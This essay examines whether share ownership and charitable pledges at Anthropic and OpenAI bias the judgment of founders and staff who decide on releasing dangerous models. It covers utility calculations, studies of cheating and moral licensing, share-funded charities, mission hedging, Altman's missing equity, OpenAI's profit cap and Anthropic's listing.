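Suppose that a decision to hold back a dangerous model lowers the share price by 10%. If a founder keeps her pledge, or already thinks of the pledged shares as gone, how much the pledge reduces her loss depends heavily on whether that loss is measured in dollars or as a proportion of her wealth.

A founder with $20.1 billion in shares, about the average for the seven, would lose about $2.0 billion in a 10% fall if she kept everything. If she kept only a fifth under the pledge, she would lose about $0.4 billion, which is 80% less.

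People may instead feel losses in proportion to what they have, so that losing a tenth of one's wealth feels equally bad to a millionaire and a billionaire. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, in which a person's satisfaction rises with the natural logarithm of her wealth. If *E* is the value of her shares, *k* the fraction she keeps and *W* her other wealth, the felt loss from a 10% fall is

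ln(*kE* + *W*) − ln(0.9*kE* + *W*).

Let *W* be $0.28 billion, roughly what each founder raised in the offering. Without the pledge, a founder's wealth falls from $20.38 billion to $18.37 billion, and the felt loss is 0.104. With the pledge, which gives away $16 billion, her wealth falls from $4.30 billion to about $3.90 billion, and the felt loss is 0.098, about 5% lower.

The table repeats the calculation for an employee with $4 million in shares and $1 million in other assets. Assuming all her shares come from her grant, the 75% row shows what she would keep if she gave the most that Anthropic matches for newer staff, and the 50% row shows the same for early staff.

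| Person | Shares kept | Loss in dollars | Company shares as part of her wealth | Felt loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 100% | $2.0 billion | 99% | 0.104 |
| Founder | 20% | $0.4 billion | 93% | 0.098 |
| Employee | 100% | $400,000 | 80% | 0.083 |
| Employee | 75% | $300,000 | 75% | 0.078 |
| Employee | 50% | $200,000 | 67% | 0.069 |
| Employee | 20% | $80,000 | 44% | 0.045 |

If an employee and the founder each gave away 80% of their shares, the employee's felt loss would fall by nearly half, while the founder's would barely change.

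The felt loss depends on how much of a person's wealth is in the company. The founder has very little other wealth compared with her shares, so after the gift her fortune is much smaller but still almost entirely in Anthropic shares, and a 10% fall in their price still takes nearly a tenth of it. The employee's $1 million outside the company rises from a fifth of her wealth to more than half after the gift, so it cushions the fall. If she had $2 million outside the company, the most that The Decoder reported staff could raise before tax in the 2025 buyback, the same gift would cut her felt loss from 0.069 to 0.029.

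More savings would help the founder in the same way. With $4 billion outside the company, the pledge would cut her felt loss from 0.087 to 0.051. With $0.28 billion outside, she would need to give away more than 98% of her shares to halve her felt loss, while the employee could halve hers by giving away about 83%. The real founders may have more than $0.28 billion outside the company, since some also sold shares in earlier tender offers.

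The wording of the pledge matters here too. If a founder gives away 80% of all her wealth, as in Fore's account, her shares and her savings shrink by the same proportion, and the felt loss stays at 0.104. If she instead sold 80% of her shares and kept the proceeds, the felt loss would be only 0.020, ignoring tax, because a fall in Anthropic's share price would not affect most of her money. Selling and giving reduce her loss in dollars by the same amount.

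If bias rises and falls with the felt loss, the exponent *a*, which links bias to the size of a stake, would be about 0.38 for the employee who gave away 80% and about 0.035 for the founder. The founder's pledge would then reduce her bias even less than the weakest case in the earlier table.

Logarithmic utility is a doubtful description of a billionaire because it treats a fall from $4.3 billion to $3.9 billion as a serious loss to someone who would hardly notice it. A more sharply curved function, which some economists prefer, gives an even stranger result. If utility is −1/wealth, giving away 80% makes the founder's felt loss about four and a half times as large, because each remaining dollar matters much more to her. This implies that donating could worsen her judgment, but a person with $4 billion left seems unlikely to feel so poor.

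Dollars are probably the better measure for a founder who wants money for what it can do in the world, since $2 billion can fund about five times as much research or political campaigning as $0.4 billion. By that measure, the pledge removes most of her personal stake, though it may leave her with a similar interest in what her charities can do. The proportional measure seems more suitable for an engineer whose shares determine whether she can buy a house or retire early. Her pledge is relatively effective by this measure, but she gives up far more comfort than the founder does. Giving away 80% of her shares leaves her with $1.8 million instead of $5 million, while the founder still has $4 billion.

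Both measures overstate the effect of a pledge that its maker isn't sure she will keep. If a founder privately thinks she is as likely as not to give away the 80%, she expects on average to keep 60% of her shares, and her expected loss from the 10% fall is $1.2 billion. Irrevocably transferring the 80% would immediately cut that loss to $0.4 billion.

### Why the founders say they are giving

Amodei presented the founders' pledge as a response to the concentration of wealth he has warned about, and wrote that "wealthy individuals have an obligation to help solve this problem". He also criticised rich people, especially in technology, who dismiss philanthropy as fraudulent or useless. The founders did not offer the pledge as a way to protect their judgment.

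A pledge to reduce inequality can reasonably look different from one meant to reduce a conflict of interest. A founder who wants to spread wealth can wait, because shares that rise in the meantime will pay for more. She can also keep control of the timing and the recipients with little harm, provided that she gives in the end. But waiting undermines a pledge meant to protect her judgment, because she will make decisions about dangerous models while she still owns the shares. For that purpose, she would do better to give them away irrevocably as early as she can, even if their price is low. The founders' pledge may still improve their judgment as a side effect, but it is revocable and has no fixed timetable, as one would expect if they designed it to reduce inequality.

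Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake in the company into a nonprofit in 2025. A spokesperson told The New York Times that they did this so they would not personally profit from it, according to KSL. Protos reports that investors paid $5.61 a share in that year's March funding round and $14.10 in the September round. The shares later listed at $83, so most of the gain came while the nonprofit owned the stake.

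## Whether a stake held for charity still biases judgment

A donor who cares about her charities still wants the shares to rise, so a pledge may change who gets the money without making her judgment more reliable.

### How a matched pledge can enlarge the stake

Suppose an early Anthropic employee with $4 million in shares pledges half of them, and the company matches her pledge at three to one. She keeps $2 million, and charities will receive $8 million, made up of her other $2 million and $6 million from the company. The pledge raises the amount she cares about that depends on the share price from $4 million to $10 million. If the shares fall by 10%, she loses $200,000 instead of $400,000, but her charities lose $800,000.

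Whether her stake has really grown depends on how much she cares about the charities' money. Let *v* be the value she places on a dollar for charity relative to a dollar for herself. If she owns shares worth *S* and pledges a fraction *p* of them, and the company adds *m* shares for each one she gives, her effective stake is

*S*[(1 − *p*) + *vp*(1 + *m*)].

The table applies this to three people who each start with $4 million in shares.

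| Value of *v* | Pledges 50%, matched three to one | Pledges 25%, matched one to one | Pledges 80%, no match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2.0 million | $3.0 million | $0.8 million |
| 0.1 | $2.8 million | $3.2 million | $1.1 million |
| 0.25 | $4.0 million | $3.5 million | $1.6 million |
| 0.5 | $6.0 million | $4.0 million | $2.4 million |
| 1 | $10.0 million | $5.0 million | $4.0 million |

With a three-to-one match, each dollar she pledges delivers four to charity, so the pledge reduces her effective stake only if she values a charitable dollar at less than a quarter of one of her own. But if she is pledging purely out of concern for the cause, the pledge is worth making only if she values a charitable dollar at a quarter or more, and then it doesn't reduce her stake.

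Some people pledge for other reasons, such as a tax deduction, their reputation or a sense of duty. If they care little about the charity's budget, a pledge does reduce their effective stake, so it should protect their judgment better than it protects a devoted donor's.

The formula treats *v* as fixed, but it probably rises as a person gets richer, because each further dollar adds less to her own life. A charity that hands out malaria nets can still buy about as many with a donor's second million as with her first. If the employee in the example believes her charity saves a life for every $5,000, then to her the 10% fall means 160 fewer lives saved. She could press for the release of a risky model with a clear conscience if she were doing it for those 160 people, though she might feel ashamed to do it to protect her own fortune.

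This reasoning is weaker for the founders, because charities might struggle to spend so much money well. The $112 billion the founders have promised is about 14 times what Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, has directed to charities since 2014, based on figures in KSL.

A sincere altruist also has a reason for caution that a selfish shareholder lacks, because she cares about the strangers a dangerous model could harm. In principle, she could weigh them against the people her donations would help. But the harm a delay might prevent is harder to estimate than the number of lives a donation might save, so wishful thinking could more easily lead her to underestimate it.

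### Cheating when someone else benefits

Psychologists have tested whether people become less honest when others share the proceeds. Wiltermuth (2011), in *Cheating more when the spoils are split*, gave 262 people nine scrambled words to solve online and paid them for each word they solved before their first miss. The third word's only solution was "taguan", an obscure name for a flying squirrel, and none of the 30 people in a pilot test had found it. Anyone who claimed to have solved it had almost certainly lied, which let them also be paid for the easier words that followed.

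| Payment for each word | Share who claimed the third word |
|---|---|
| $1 to the participant | 27% |
| $2 to the participant | 22% |
| $1 each to the participant and a friend | 43% |
| $1 each to the participant and a stranger | 37% |
| $2 to a stranger | 16% |

The gap between 22% and 37% is barely significant by the usual statistical standard. The gap between 27% and 37% could easily be chance, because the group that earned $1 alone had only 30 people. But Wiltermuth found the same pattern with number puzzles, five of which had no solution. On average, participants who worked only for themselves claimed to have solved about 0.7 of those five, while participants who shared the money with a stranger claimed about 1.1.

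People in the first experiment said they would rather have an extra dollar themselves than give it to a friend, so valuing the friend's dollar more highly probably wasn't why they cheated more. Wiltermuth's explanation is that a second beneficiary makes cheating easier to justify. Participants did rate cheating as slightly less unethical when it also helped someone else.

In *Self-serving altruism?*, Gino, Ayal and Ariely (2013) had 107 students solve number puzzles and report their own scores, and secretly checked the reports against the students' worksheets. When the student and a stranger each earned $1 per puzzle, 56% of students exaggerated their scores, compared with 28% when the student earned $2 alone and 23% when the student earned $1 alone. Cheaters who shared the earnings with a stranger reported less guilt than the other cheaters and rated themselves as better people.

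Another of their experiments separates the motive to help others from the motive to help oneself. In it, 128 students each did 20 sums in their heads. The answer to each sum appeared on the screen unless the student pressed a key to block it. Students let an average of 11.3 answers appear when they and a stranger both gained, 8.4 when only they gained and 8.2 when only the stranger did. Cheating for a stranger therefore seems about as common as cheating for oneself. However, every group had payment tied to the answers, so the experiment can't show how many answers students would have let appear out of laziness or curiosity.

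An employee who pledges half her shares and keeps the rest resembles the participants who split the money. On these results, she might be more willing to slant a safety report than a colleague who pledged nothing, because she would gain personally and could also tell herself that the money helps charity. An employee who pledged all her shares would have the same excuse but would not gain personally.

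The comparison is loose, though. These participants cheated researchers out of a few dollars, while a false safety report could hurt the people a donor hopes to help. The experiments also measured deliberate cheating, whereas an employee is more likely to gradually adopt a convenient belief without noticing. She wouldn't think she had done anything wrong, so an excuse that eases guilt should matter less to her.

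The 2013 paper also needs caution because of other work by Gino and Ariely, who co-wrote it. In 2025 Harvard revoked Gino's tenure after finding research misconduct in four other papers. A journal had already retracted one of these, which Ariely co-wrote, because of fabricated data. Both deny fabricating data. The 2013 paper was not among the four, but it contains a small error: one test in the experiment with 107 students uses a number that fits a sample of 128. Wiltermuth's earlier results also support the finding, so it doesn't depend on this paper alone.

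### Whether a good deed excuses a later lapse

A pledge could also affect a donor's judgment through moral licensing, psychologists' term for the idea that people who have done something good feel freer to behave badly afterwards. An employee who has pledged millions to charity may feel she has proved her integrity, and so check her own reasoning less carefully.

In *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners* (2009), Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin asked 46 students to write a story about themselves using flattering, neutral or unflattering words. The students could then promise up to $10 to charity. Those who used flattering words promised $1.07 on average, compared with $2.71 after neutral words and $5.30 after unflattering ones. In 2014, Blanken and colleagues reported three attempts to replicate this work, none of which found the effect.

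Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (2015) and estimated an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. If that is right, a person who has just done a good deed would behave worse than a person who hasn't about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if good deeds had no effect. Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones. The average study had only 81 participants, but would have needed about 330 for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of this size. Most studies that small should have failed to detect it, so researchers or journals may have left many failures unpublished.

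Kuper and Bott corrected for publication bias in *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?* (2019). They estimated the effect at −0.05, effectively zero, using a method that looks at how the effect shrinks as studies get larger, and at 0.18 using one that models journals' preference for significant results. Both methods can be badly wrong when studies differ as much as these do, but moral licensing is a minor worry under either estimate. A public pledge may even have the opposite effect, if the donor tries to live up to it.

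### Charities that depend on the shares

A charity that owns Anthropic shares, or expects gifts from people who do, has a conflict of interest of its own if its work includes judging the company. That applies to groups that test AI models, campaign for regulation or report on the industry.

Many of these groups have ties to effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give where their money does the most good. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one of the movement's conferences in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Transformer, which covers AI companies, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving. That grantmaker's largest donor is Dustin Moskovitz, the early Anthropic investor who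 moved his stake into a nonprofit in 2025.

In September 2026 Kevin Bass, a writer on Substack, alleged that METR, a nonprofit that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, had funding traceable to Anthropic shares through Moskovitz's foundations. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* covered the claim without checking it. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. METR says it takes no funding from AI developers, though they give it free use of their models. Even if Bass is right about the money, that alone wouldn't show that METR was lenient with Anthropic.

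The share price may matter less to a group funded by gifts of shares than its donors' goodwill. Suppose an AI safety group spends $10 million a year and gets 60% of it from Anthropic staff, who each give a fixed number of shares. If the group publishes a damning report and the shares fall by 10%, it loses $600,000 a year. If the report offends the donors and they stop giving, the group loses $6 million a year. Some donors may want Anthropic to face tough critics and would give more, but the group can't be sure of that when it decides what to publish.

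A group can protect itself by limiting how much of its budget comes from people with a stake in one company and keeping enough in reserve to survive if they leave. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, told KSL that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. The movement had lost one of its main backers, Sam Bankman-Fried, who went to prison for cryptocurrency fraud.

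### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic also plans a charitable stake that the company itself will own. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the company will put 5% of its shares into the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approve. The board may then add 2% of the shares for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline, which Anthropic did not disclose when it announced the fund in October 2026.

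Suppose the baseline is the offer valuation of $1.5 trillion, at which 5% of the shares is worth $75 billion. If the company's value rose by half, to $2.25 trillion, the fund could own 7%, worth about $158 billion, which is more than double the value of its original holding. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* describes Google's 2005 commitment of 1% of its equity to philanthropy as an earlier example, but that commitment had no reported provision of this kind.

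Anyone who cares about the fund's causes therefore has more reason to want growth than a fixed 5% would give them, especially when the company is close to the next threshold. If Anthropic were about to reach $2.25 trillion, delaying a new model could cost the fund a further 2% of the shares, worth $45 billion. The board could use its discretion to weaken this incentive, but the directors who decide on the extra shares also oversee the company's strategy.

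Most employees will probably feel less attached to the fund than to charities they have chosen themselves. Its purposes are still vague. It might give to nonprofits, pay money directly to "specific populations" or help workers AI has harmed. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, said in an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News that the announcement was more a statement of intent than an act.

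The fund may have more influence on those who receive its money. A group that speaks for displaced workers, for example, could come to depend on grants from a company it has good reason to criticise. Anthropic has ruled out spending the fund's equity on lobbying or political donations, but a grantee might keep quiet without being asked. The fund is a limited liability company, which has to disclose less than a private foundation, so outsiders may not learn which of Anthropic's critics it pays.

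### Giving to other causes and selling early

Employees could avoid making Anthropic's critics dependent on their donations by giving to causes unrelated to AI. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has little reason to publish an opinion on Anthropic's models, so its dependence on the company's shares would do little harm to public debate. But a donor who wants GiveDirectly to have more money still hopes that the shares will rise, so this protects only the recipients from the conflict of interest. AI safety groups would also lose some of the donors who understand their work best.

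Selling the shares soon after the transfer also removes the donor's stake in them. If the charities in the first example sold their $8 million in shares, the money that depends on Anthropic's share price would fall from $10 million to the $2 million the employee kept. She might still hope to give more shares later, and the charities might still worry about offending her, but a higher share price would no longer increase the value of the gift she had already made. Charities can't sell shares that employees have only pledged or can't yet transfer because of the lock-up.

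Moskovitz has only partly addressed his conflict of interest, because by his own account his foundation still holds the shares. Protos reports that Forbes estimated the stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic. At the offer valuation, that would be worth as much as $12 billion, more than Coefficient Giving has ever directed to charities. Much of what he can give away may therefore still depend on the company. He also hasn't said publicly which nonprofit holds the shares, so outsiders can't easily tell whose grants depend on them.

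A charity might not want to sell early because it could miss a large gain. Anthropic's shares rose almost fifteenfold between the March 2025 funding round and the listing, so a charity that sold at the March price gave up more than 90% of what its shares would have been worth at the listing. Its trustees can fairly say that they owe the people they serve the best return they can get. But the more they expect the shares to rise, the greater their stake in Anthropic's success.

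### Holding AI shares as a hedge

Some people who fear fast AI progress have a better reason to keep AI shares than the hope of a high return. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2017), the economist Roth Tran argues that a foundation trying to reduce a harmful activity may do better to buy more shares in the companies that profit from it, although investors who object to a company usually sell. She calls this strategy mission hedging. If smoking increases, for example, tobacco shares tend to rise, so an anti-smoking foundation that owns them has more money when it needs more. If smoking dies out, the shares become worthless, but the foundation no longer needs the money.

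Her model shows when this works. A foundation invests its endowment, an outside shock then changes both the value of its investments and the level of the harmful activity, and the foundation spends what it has on reducing the harm. If it moves a little money from asset *k* to asset *j*, its expected utility changes by

E[*U*ₐ]E[*r*ⱼ − *r*ₖ] + (*β*ⱼ − *β*ₖ)Cov(*U*ₐ, *r*ₘ − *r*_f) + Cov(*U*ₐ, *ε*ⱼ − *ε*ₖ).

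*U*ₐ is how much good an extra dollar does, and *r* is an asset's return. The first term measures the difference in expected return. In the second term, *β* is how strongly an asset moves with the whole stock market, whose return above the risk-free rate is *r*ₘ − *r*_f. The third term is the hedge. In it, *ε* is the part of an asset's return that is specific to the company, and the term is positive if that part is high when an extra dollar does the most good.

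For AI, people can disagree about whether that third term is positive or negative. Suppose that fast and slow progress are equally likely and that a safety foundation has $100 million. In AI shares, the money would become $150 million if progress is fast and $50 million if it is slow. In an ordinary fund, it would stay at $100 million either way. If a dollar does three times as much good when progress is fast, the AI shares would do 25% more good on average than the ordinary fund, but they would do 25% less if a dollar does three times as much good when progress is slow.

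Fast progress makes the problem more urgent, which strengthens the case for the hedge. But it also leaves less time to train researchers or complete long projects, and more money can't easily make up for that. Other AI shareholders would be richer too. KSL cites an estimate that the valuations of leading American AI companies could already add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. In a boom, a safety group might have plenty of money but too few people to hire.

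The hedge also suits outsiders much better than people who work at AI developers. In the basic version of Roth Tran's model, the foundation's investment has no effect on the harmful activity. That assumption is reasonable for an anti-smoking charity with a few tobacco shares. But an evaluator at Anthropic helps decide how fast and how safely AI advances. If her shares make her slightly more willing to approve a risky model, the hedge raises the chance of the harm it insures against.

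Roth Tran notes a similar problem for charities in a footnote, which is that staff might do less to oppose a company if they know their salaries depend on its shares. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Mission insurance* (2019), she called mission hedging "a specific strategy for specific foundations".

Her paper suggests buying related assets instead of the objectionable company's own shares, such as shares in a maker of tobacco-related medical devices for smoking. An AI safety group that wanted the hedge could buy shares in chip makers, which also tend to profit when AI advances quickly. The group would still gain from an AI boom but would have less to lose by publishing bad news about a single developer.

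## Refusing, capping or selling equity

A donor can still care about the share price after giving away her equity, at least until the charity sells it. An employee can avoid this interest in the share price by refusing equity or selling it. A company can also cap the total return on its equity.

### Sam Altman's missing stake

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is the best-known person to have refused equity in an AI developer. When he testified about AI regulation before a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked whether he made a lot of money. Altman replied that OpenAI paid him enough for health insurance, that he had no equity in it, and that he did the job because he loved it.

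Altman still had almost no equity in OpenAI in October 2026, as Dina reported in *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (2026). He told Vanity Fair that he had no direct equity, only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment by Y Combinator, the startup investor he once ran. He had not mentioned this exposure to the senators, but it was so small that it would hardly have changed the meaning of his answer. Until 2024 he also legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests outside partners' money in young AI companies. OpenAI called his ownership temporary and said he had no financial interest in the fund.

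Altman's larger interests are in other companies. NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* lists Reddit, Stripe and Helion among the investments behind his wealth, and puts his OpenAI salary at about $76,000. Reddit licenses its users' posts to OpenAI, Stripe handles payments for purchases in ChatGPT, and Helion, which is trying to build a fusion power plant, has reportedly discussed selling OpenAI electricity. When OpenAI announced the Reddit deal in 2024, it disclosed that Altman was a shareholder and said that its chief operating officer had led the negotiations and its independent directors had approved the deal.

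That precaution can stop Altman from steering a contract towards a company he partly owns, but he still has a financial interest in how fast OpenAI grows, because growth creates business for its suppliers. Suppose he had $2 billion in companies that sell to OpenAI, and their value fell by 2% whenever OpenAI's fell by 10%. If delaying a model cut OpenAI's value by 10%, he would lose $40 million, as much as an employee with $400 million in OpenAI shares.

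Owning no OpenAI shares could make a conflict of interest over a particular contract worse. If OpenAI overpaid a supplier by $100 million and Altman owned 10% of the supplier, he would gain about $10 million. If he also owned 7% of OpenAI, he would lose about $7 million on those shares, leaving a net gain of about $3 million. Without OpenAI shares, he would keep the full $10 million.

Outsiders may soon find it easier to examine such deals. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026) predicted that the filing would bring closer scrutiny of Altman's investments. Listed American companies must disclose significant transactions in which their executives have a material interest.

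The 7% in the example is the stake OpenAI reportedly considered giving Altman in September 2024, during talks about restructuring. Altman told staff there were no plans to give him a giant stake. The chairman, Bret Taylor, said the board had discussed whether Altman should have equity but had not discussed figures. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025 without granting him any. A 7% stake, if undiluted by later fundraising, would have been worth about $60 billion at the March 2026 valuation of $852 billion.

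Equity that a person only hopes to receive can also influence their judgment. If Altman had thought in 2024 that he had a one-in-ten chance of receiving 7% of a company worth about $150 billion, his expected stake would have been about $1 billion, even though he owned no shares. Refusing equity therefore protects a person's judgment best when they have also ruled out accepting it later.

By autumn 2026 Altman was calling his refusal a mistake. He told Vanity Fair that it had become a "big trust-destroying thing". According to Infobae's *Altman dijo que quienes dejaron OpenAI para crear laboratorios rivales* (2026), he told the podcaster Raj Shamani that it had confused people, because it departs from the usual reasons for founding a company. Both complaints concern how he looks to others, so they are not evidence about whether owning shares would have changed how soundly he judged OpenAI's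 models.

When Vanity Fair's interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, Altman said that "would be closer to true". He said he wanted the most interesting and influential job in the world, and to leave a mark. A long pause in development could threaten those goals, just as it would threaten a shareholder's wealth. Altman also said there was nothing else he wanted to buy, so refusing shares may have removed an incentive that was already weak.

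People who are already rich can most easily refuse equity, but in this industry their wealth is often invested in companies that do business with AI developers. Someone who isn't rich gives up far more to be independent, as Daniel Kokotajlo was prepared to do when he left OpenAI in 2024.

One person's refusal of equity also leaves his colleagues with a financial interest in the share price. Altman told Vanity Fair that after a listing OpenAI would put its mission before its share price, and that if the price fell, "then it falls". He would lose very little directly, but most of the people who would have to carry out such a decision would lose some of their savings.

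### Greg Brockman's journal

OpenAI's president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, did take equity, which NDTV Profit reports was worth nearly $30 billion earlier in 2026. At The New York Times's DealBook Summit, Brockman said he had urged Altman to take some too, and that this was one of the few things they had disagreed about. Because Altman has almost no equity, their reported agreement on most things is some evidence that equity doesn't strongly shape how executives want to run an AI company. It is only weak evidence, since they have worked closely together for more than a decade, Altman has his own interests in OpenAI's growth, and neither had much reason to discuss their disagreements on stage.

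Brockman's private journal is a rarer kind of evidence because it records his thinking as he made decisions. It became public through a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, another co-founder, accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. In a journal entry from 2017, when the founders were discussing whether to create a for-profit company, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion.

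The entry shows that Brockman was thinking about his own wealth during those discussions, but people often wonder what a decision will earn them and then decide on other grounds. By Thompson's definition, Brockman would have had a conflict of interest even if he had never written the question down.

In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI accused Musk of quoting misleading fragments of Brockman's journal, and printed longer passages. Musk's court filing had quoted the conclusion that Brockman and a fellow founder, Ilya Sutskever, truly wanted a "b-corp", a for-profit company with a public-benefit purpose. According to OpenAI, Brockman went on to rank three options in the same entry: the b-corp first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and leaving to start something new third. He also wrote that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him. OpenAI says Brockman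 and Sutskever doubted a nonprofit could raise the billions they needed.

This context makes it less likely that the founders simply wanted to get rich. However, the passages OpenAI printed concern the company's structure and its dealings with Musk, and don't include the question about $1 billion. A jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman On Why He Has Become A "Bad Guy"*. A jury can do that whatever the defendants' motives were, so the verdict doesn't show how much money mattered to Brockman.

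The notes also suggest how money could influence a leader who owns no shares. In Brockman's record of a November 2017 conversation, Altman said his own views on the structure were weak compared with his wish to make Brockman and Sutskever happy, and that he was willing to work out the b-corp if they would not be happy with the nonprofit. The notes don't show that money was what would have made them happy. But a leader depends on his colleagues, and colleagues who own equity want, among other things, its value to rise.

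When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, about 700 employees threatened to resign, and he returned within days. Staff had been expecting a tender offer at a valuation of about $86 billion, which might have collapsed without him. Altman credits their support to a shared mission. Many of them probably did believe in it, but they also had a lot of money to lose if he stayed away.

### How OpenAI capped its profits

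In March 2019, OpenAI created its for-profit company, which it called "capped-profit" and described as a compromise between a nonprofit's purpose and a startup's need for money and staff. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed multiple, and anything above that would belong to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected lower multiples for later ones. OpenAI also restricted directors' financial stakes.

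A capped stake pays the smaller of two amounts, its uncapped value *V* and the cap *C*:

payoff = min(*V*, *C*).

A $1 million stake capped at 100 times its original value can pay out at most $100 million. When the stake has grown to 30 times its original value, it is worth $30 million, and a 10% fall in the company's value costs the holder $3 million. At 150 times, it would be worth $150 million without the cap. A 10% fall would reduce that to $135 million, which is still above the cap, so the holder would receive $100 million either way.

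| Growth of the stake | Value without the cap | Payoff with the cap | Cost of a 10% fall with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 times | $1 million | $1 million | $0.1 million |
| 30 times | $30 million | $30 million | $3 million |
| 100 times | $100 million | $100 million | $10 million |
| 105 times | $105 million | $100 million | $5.5 million |
| 150 times | $150 million | $100 million | $0 |

The cap therefore does not change a holder's exposure until her stake comes close to it. Her possible loss is greatest at 100 times, where a 10% fall costs her $10 million and a 10% rise earns her nothing. A purely selfish holder would be very cautious at that point. Once the stake passes about 111 times, a 10% fall no longer affects her.

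The cap matters even before the stake reaches it if a decision could lead to an enormous gain. Suppose the stake is worth 60 times its original value, and the company is considering a reckless release with a one-in-five chance of raising it to 400 times and a four-in-five chance of reducing it to 10. Without a cap, the stake would be worth $88 million on average after the release, more than the $60 million she already has. With the cap, the average is only $28 million, because she can't collect more than $100 million if the release succeeds.

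But a release that would probably raise her stake from 30 to 40 times its original value would earn her $10 million with or without the cap, so she has as much reason as any shareholder to overlook a warning about the model. Most decisions at an AI developer probably involve gains below the cap like this one, so a cap is better suited to discouraging a bid for world-changing profits than to making routine safety reports more reliable.

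A cap also does little to reduce conflicts of interest among people who join late, unless their multiple is much lower. If someone received equity at the $852 billion valuation of March 2026 with a cap of 100 times, the company would have to be worth about $85 trillion, a large part of the world's annual output, before the cap affected her. A company can also loosen its own cap. The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI's cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would rise to more than 600 times within a decade.

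The design also did not eliminate the extreme gains, which would have gone to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's directors controlled the company, and although they could not have kept the money, they might have wanted the nonprofit to have trillions of dollars for good causes.

OpenAI abandoned the cap in October 2025, when its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Staff and investors received ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control, and Microsoft held roughly 27% of the company, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. In January 2026 OpenAI valued the foundation's shares at about $130 billion. The foundation is now entitled to a fraction of the company's value, whatever that value is, instead of everything above the caps.

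An employee with ordinary shares has no upper limit on her exposure. If her $1 million stake grows to 150 times its original value, a 10% fall costs her $15 million, whereas under the cap it would cost her nothing.

Altman told staff in May 2025 that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. That is a reasonable argument about who should get the profits, since no single company would then collect most of them. It is less convincing as an argument about employees' judgment, because an extreme gain can still tempt someone at one of several racing companies to take a gamble, and the race gives her another reason to take it. OpenAI's better defence is that investors and recruits had less reason to accept capped shares when they could buy or earn uncapped ones at a rival.

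### Selling in tender offers and at the listing

Employees can sell without waiting for the company to redesign its equity, if someone is allowed to buy. At a private company this usually means a tender offer. In April 2026 Anthropic completed one in which selected holders, including current and former staff, sold about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, for a total of $4.66 billion (IBTimes UK, *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*). The shares listed at $83 seven months later, so the sellers together gave up about $10.3 billion in further gains.

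They could not have known this in April, and the price might have fallen instead. But people who expect their company to succeed will expect to give up large gains by selling, and they are also the people most likely to underestimate its models' dangers. OpenAI allowed staff to sell more than $10 billion of shares in a tender offer in October 2025, and they sold about $6.6 billion, so some evidently preferred to keep shares they could have sold.

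Anthropic's founders sold only about 1.4% of their holdings at the listing. Anthropic (2026) announced that existing stockholders would sell 23,648,646 of the 980 million shares in the offering. The seven co-founders were the only sellers among them, as Mascarenhas and Lipschultz reported in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. The seven raised $1.96 billion between them, about $280 million each, and kept holdings worth about $138.9 billion at the offer price, by the count in Gulf News' *Who are the seven founders worth nearly $20b each after Anthropic’s IPO?*

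Investors would probably have bought more. They ordered at least six times the shares on offer, and Anthropic raised its own part of the sale from 801 million shares to 956 million. Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks had bought another 147 million shares from the company by the time the offering closed. The founders' part of the sale did not change. Still, they could hardly have sold most of their shares at once. Halving their stakes would have meant selling about 850 million shares, almost as many as the company sold before the banks' extra purchase, and founders selling that many might have deterred buyers.

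Founders often keep shares to keep control, but that reason is weak at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share, owned by a company the founders set up, that carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters and no claim on profits. On that description, the founders could sell many of their ordinary shares and lose little of their voting power. This would reduce their financial stake but leave them with the kind of power that Altman says motivates him.

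The sale did little to protect the founders from losses in the first days of trading. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $81.91 on November 24, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Over that period each founder's remaining 237 million shares lost about $7 billion on paper, while the $280 million each had received from the sale was safe. A $1.18 fall in the share price costs each founder as much as they received from the sale.

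### What a seller keeps

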